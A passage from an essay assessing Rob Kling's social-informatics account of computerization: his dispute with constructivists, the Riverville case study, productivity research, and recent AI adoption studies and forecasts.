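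Kling had the stronger argument on this point, and he could have restated his database example in Hutchby's terms. Software that requires programming makes managers dependent on programmers if they can't program themselves, but managers who can program may not need that help. The effect is real, though relative to people's skills. Brey's mild constructivists would accept that, although they mostly study how technologies are developed, while Kling studied how they are used.

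The constructivist argument is stronger for claims about authority than for claims about plugs. UMIS gave the agencies an advantage with the auditors only because the auditors believed in computer counts. If the auditors had stopped believing in them, the agencies would have lost that advantage, even with the same computer printing the same reports. Kling's view allowed for this, since he and Scacchi described computers as social objects as well as tools. He could accept much of what Grint and Woolgar noticed about Ruth and still maintain his point about the socket.

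### Whether criticism needs facts about machines

The dispute was also political. Kling wanted to be able to say that a system harmed the people who used it, and a strict follower of the symmetry principle cannot say so. Strong constructivists reply that their work still has political uses. Wiebe Bijker, one of the founders of the approach, thought it could show people that a technology might have turned out differently and that they could influence it. Jane Millar, reviewing Grint and Woolgar's book in *Ghouls in the machine*, was convinced by their similar argument that skepticism enriches political debate by exposing more alternatives.

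Woolgar also saw a danger in the realist position. The political theorist Langdon Winner had argued that the New York planner Robert Moses built low bridges over his parkways to keep out buses, and therefore the poor people who rode them. Woolgar warned in 1993 against accepting any such political interpretation "in the guise of its being true". He thought that refusing to accept interpretations in this way helped protect basic liberties. Brey answers that a person can claim a statement is true without being dogmatic about it, and that Woolgar gave no argument that such claims undermine anybody's freedom.

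Brey also doubts that the constructivists' politics works, because powerful groups can take apart an opponent's account as easily as weak ones can. He cites Sheila Jasanoff's examples of their doing so. Riverville shows how this might happen. A caseworker complains that UMIS takes time and provides no benefit in return. If that is only one reading of the system, its director can offer another, and the director has the brochure to support it and a mayor who listens. Counting the hours spent on cards would make the complaint hard to dismiss.

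Brey proposes that analysts take the side of the less privileged group and present its view as the technology's "actual character", even if they know that their analysis is a "mere" social construction too. He cites Kling's 1992 article among the works that support this kind of realist analysis. But critics who followed this proposal would be claiming more than they believe, and an official who found that out would have a good excuse to ignore them. Kling did not need this strategy, because he thought the caseworkers' complaint was true.

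## How Kling's verdict has held up since 1991

Kling judged whole sectors as well as single offices. In the 1991 essay he concluded that computerization had brought large structural changes to banking, travel reservations, copy typing and data brokerage, in which third parties sell records about people to businesses. He thought it had barely changed schooling. He placed most white-collar work in between, with real but procedural changes.

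The four transformed activities all involve records or text, but that alone doesn't explain Kling's list. A bank deposit is an entry in a ledger, a reservation is an entry against a seat, and a copy typist's whole job was to reproduce other people's words. Insurance offices also work with records, yet Kling thought that most office work had changed only in its procedures.

Kling's judgments at the two ends of his list have held up well. Many travelers now book their own flights, which took away much of the travel agents' trade, and few companies still employ anyone just to retype drafts. Schools have bought many computers since 1991, but a teacher still takes a class of children of about the same age through a set curriculum. The pandemic forced many schools to teach online in 2020, and most returned to their classrooms when they could, which suggests that laptops and video lessons were not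 an adequate replacement.

Kling also estimated that such changes might take a small unit one or two years, some organizations close to a decade, and a sector longer still. These time scales make his verdict hard to refute early. Someone who predicted in 1991 that computers would transform schools could say that classrooms had had them for only about ten years, and Kling could answer that he had only reported the lack of change so far. Neither could be proved wrong for another decade. The time scales also weaken some of his own evidence. He visited Riverville two or three years after the mayor had reorganized the agencies, which by his own estimate was too soon to judge the system's effect on a whole city government.

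### McCarthy's forecast and the public Internet

In his note, written eleven years before the essay, McCarthy separated the effects of computers on daily life from scientific and engineering achievements and their application to productivity. He wrote that only the effects on daily life were just getting started. He was right about daily life, but if he meant that the gains in productivity were already well under way, he was too optimistic, as economists discovered a few years later.

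Kling later agreed that a large change had begun. In *Learning About Information Technologies and Social Change* (2000), he announced a "new era of computerization" in which networked systems were becoming part of daily life for a significant share of the public. As recently as 1995, according to figures he cites, 28.8 million Americans aged 16 and over had access to the Internet and about 182 million did not. He explained that researchers had concentrated on organizations through the 1970s and 1980s because most of the computers were there. His 1991 verdict therefore covers computer use at work and is a poor guide to how people would use computers at home.

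Kling could hardly have accounted for the World Wide Web. Tim Berners-Lee proposed it in March 1989, eight months before Kling's keynote address, and almost nobody outside Berners-Lee's laboratory had heard of it. McCarthy had described this difficulty with future inventions.

Kling has a better case than McCarthy on who makes decisions about computerization. McCarthy thought that even in a totalitarian society "decisions are made retail", by individuals and organizations pursuing their own ends, and that the decision to introduce a computer system is no different from any other. But opening the Internet to the public was a wholesale decision, which Kling called "arguably the most pivotal public policy choice" behind the rise of networked computing. He also gave some credit to the Clinton–Gore White House and to excited journalists. *Big data, bigger dilemmas* (2015) treats the American campaign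 for Internet access in those years as a prominent example of a computerization movement. Once the network was open, buyers chose for themselves what to do with it, so McCarthy's account fits this later stage much better than it fits the opening of the network.

Kling did less well at forecasting household use. He distinguished technological access, meaning suitable equipment, from social access, meaning the know-how and money to use it well. He expected social access to remain "vexing for many people", while some analysts believed that time and markets would solve most problems of access. Kling relied on HomeNet, a study of ordinary households that went online. More than 70 percent of these households called the help desk, and after a year the participants' initial computer skill still limited how much they used the Internet.

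That was good evidence about the machines of 1997, but the analysts who trusted time and markets were closer to right about basic use. Nearly all American adults now use the Internet, many of them on phones that need hardly any of the configuration the HomeNet families struggled with. Kling's distinction still applies to harder tasks, since someone who can watch videos on a phone can't necessarily tell a sound medical site from a fraudulent one.

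Kling was more successful when he doubted a prediction than when he made one. In *Social Informatics*, Kling (2000) disputed the claim by pundits such as the management writer Peter Drucker that online courses would replace residential universities. He asked who would want such courses. Adults living far from a campus might, but many teenagers go to college partly for the company, and residential campuses still exist. He called the repeated failure of predictions an important finding of his field, though generalizing from it is risky. In the same article he asked whether firms like Amazon would take business from physical stores, and they did.

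Kling's comparison of two electronic journals is better evidence for his general view than his forecasts are. Both journals began in 1997, ran on working software, and invited readers to comment on articles before acceptance. A European association of AI researchers sponsored one of them and appointed a board of active scientists. A single postdoctoral researcher set up the other, designed it to run without editors, and let anonymous readers vote. By the end of 1999, the sponsored journal had accepted 58 articles and the other had accepted none. The journals differed in their founders' scientific standing as well as their rules, so the comparison can't show that the voting system was at fault, but it does show that a journal needs more than software.

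### Productivity and reorganized work

Output per hour is easier to measure than social relationships, and for a long time the measurements did not support the idea of a computer revolution. Kling reports that labor productivity in American nonfarm businesses grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1960 to 1973, but by only 1.1 percent a year from 1973 to 1996. From the late 1980s, firms put about half of their capital spending into computers and telecommunications. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

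Some economists blamed the statistics for the weak productivity gains from computers, and others thought that the stock of computers was still too small or that the benefits needed more time. Researchers who studied organizations also pointed to how people used computers. A manager asks for more detailed reports because the system can print them, and an author writes six drafts instead of two. The decisions and the manuscript may be better, but the office doesn't finish more work.

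Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt looked at individual firms instead of national totals. According to Kling's account of their 1998 findings, firms that computerized heavily and organized themselves appropriately were more productive than average. Heavy computerizers that did not organize appropriately did worse than firms that computerized less. The gap between the two groups of heavy computerizers was about 10 percent. This result, from outside Kling's research group, is close to what his comparison of Coast Pharmaceutical and Western Mortgage would suggest.

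One weakness of the finding is that capable managers may both organize work well and choose their computers well, in which case it partly reflects their ability. Case studies help by showing what the reorganization consists of. Kling identifies the consulting firm that Orlikowski studied as Price Waterhouse, which bought 10,000 copies of Lotus Notes in 1989 and expected consultants to adopt it without persuasion. Learning the program took 20 to 30 hours. Consultants had to charge nearly all their time to clients at about $150 an hour, and the firm gave them no internal account for training time, so a junior consultant would have had to bill a client at least $3,000 to learn it. Ernst & Young, a competitor, built an organization around the same program. By 1997 it had 22 networks of consultants, each with a half-time employee who collected lessons from projects and pruned the databases. This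 gave its consultants a reason to use the program, though Kling doesn't report that the firm earned more as a result.

In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David compared computers to electric power, which he argued took decades to raise productivity because factories first had to be rebuilt around it. If David's comparison is right, the slow growth before 1996 was weak evidence against a computer revolution. American productivity growth did speed up in the second half of the 1990s, although it slowed again about a decade later. *From Augmentation to Reconstruction* (2026), a paper on the disruption AI may cause, cites David as well as Brynjolfsson and Hitt.

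Productivity is also different from transformation, so the firm studies bear on Kling's question mainly because the useful reorganizations often gave teams and individual employees more authority. In those cases, the firms that gained most from computers had also restructured a relationship. Kling would have called the other reorganizations procedural, and there seem to have been many.

### Who benefited

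The number of people whose jobs involved computers rose enormously in the same period. Sawyer and Tapia (2002), in *The Computerization of Work*, give approximate figures for the United States, in millions:

| | 1970 | 1980 | 1990 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information technology workers | 1.2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.1 |
| Other direct users | 1.4 | 4.1 | 8.2 | 10.3 |
| Indirect users | 7.3 | 12.4 | 57.7 | 69.1 |
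| All workers | 80.1 | 95.8 | 102.7 | 110.9 |

(The bottom row apparently counts the whole workforce, since the other rows do not add up to it.)

By these figures, computers affected about an eighth of workers in 1970 and three quarters in 2000. Most of the growth is in indirect users, such as hourly employees whose employers use software to assign shifts and record arrivals. The line between direct and indirect use is doubtful, however. A government survey found that a little over half of employed Americans used a computer at work in 2001, so the category of direct users must be very narrow. The jump in indirect use during the 1980s may also be partly due to the table's mixture of sources.

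Kling's evidence lacks indirect users, which is a serious gap. He interviewed clerks, caseworkers and managers, who handled the systems or read the reports. Scheduling software now changes some shop assistants' hours every week, though they may never touch the program. For them the change could be much more than procedural, and it would probably give the employer more power.

Kling predicted that the advocates of a computer revolution would mainly benefit people who were already powerful, whatever the advocates intended. Sawyer and Tapia describe a later example that fits this political forecast, from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency. Under Presidents Reagan and Bush, the agency put most of its computing resources into civil defense, in line with the administration's concern for national security. Its disaster planners were left with too few, and the agency then coped badly with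 Hurricanes Hugo and Andrew. Sawyer later worked with Kling, so the choice of example isn't quite independent, but other researchers did the study.

The largest exception is the computer industry itself. Amazon dates from 1994 and Google from 1998, and both became more powerful than most of the companies that dominated American business when Kling wrote. A theory of reinforcement doesn't explain their rise, because it describes what happens inside an organization that buys a system, and these firms grew by selling services to everyone. One could defend the forecast on the grounds that wealth still ended up in few hands, but not the same hands as before.

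Kling admitted that critics of the revolution had no coherent alternative. They could say who would lose from a system but not what kind of computing they would prefer. Critics of AI now face a similar complaint. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *The left is missing out on AI*, argues that the political left has largely refused to engage with the technology and so has left the debate to the right. His article quotes an OpenAI employee who says that the left has abdicated. That employee has an interest in what counts as serious engagement, and opposing a technology is also a position.

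### Artificial intelligence

Han, Gstrein and colleagues (2025) apply Kling's ideas to AI in *Every wave carries a sense of déjà vu*. They treat the push to adopt AI as a computerization movement and conclude that shared beliefs have mattered as much as technical innovation. That may explain why organizations buy AI before they know what it will do for them, though it doesn't explain what happens afterward.

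*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) counts personal computing, the Internet, mobile networks and AI as four technological revolutions in fifty years. It argues that automation reached further and adoption came faster with each one. The reach of automation and the speed of adoption, like Toffler's figures for home computers, don't measure relationships between people.

An experiment by Eleanor Dillon and colleagues, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), comes closer to Kling's question. The researchers gave a randomly chosen half of several thousand office workers an AI tool inside their usual email and document software. Those who used it regularly spent less time on email but about as much time in meetings as before. Workers can change how they answer email on their own, but they need their colleagues' agreement to hold fewer meetings. The change was procedural in Kling's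 terms, which the study does not use. However, the tool was an assistant in its first year, and AI has advanced since then.

Kling held that most computer systems do not run without human intervention. UMIS, for example, was useless unless caseworkers filled in its cards. This premise is out of date for a growing share of programming, because an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal through many steps on its own, needs much less of this help. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that coding agents had "exploded in usefulness and popularity".

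People still have to decide what an agent should do, give it access to the right systems and judge the result. Sawyer and Tapia call the effort of getting a computer to do what people need "articulation work", and they found it in every occupation they studied. The current dispute is largely about how much of this work will remain.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, consider AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organizational change will set the pace of its social effects. They call the view that superintelligence will overcome human and organizational obstacles "technological determinism." Their subject is AI policy, not Kling, but he could have agreed with most of this. As evidence, they point to a gap in AI performance between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When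 they had frontier agents write research papers, expert reviewers "unambiguously" rejected the papers. This result applies only to the agents they tested, and they plan to repeat the test as models improve.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects the obstacle to disappear soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, start from an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that the AI company Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI causes perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI that a company would rather rely on alone than employ the world's best human researchers without it. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had reported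 that their forecasts had hardly changed. The forecast has moved a long way in three months and depends heavily on METR's estimate, which is uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by any speedup between 1.3 and 3 times.

Kling's time scales do not rule the forecast out. He allowed small units one or two years to change, and a research group is a small unit. Kapoor and colleagues have a stronger case about hospitals, courts and schools. But if even one company reached the point that Lifland and colleagues describe, the change would be more than procedural, because that company would no longer depend on its researchers. Riverville still depended on its caseworkers, who could have stopped filling in the cards.
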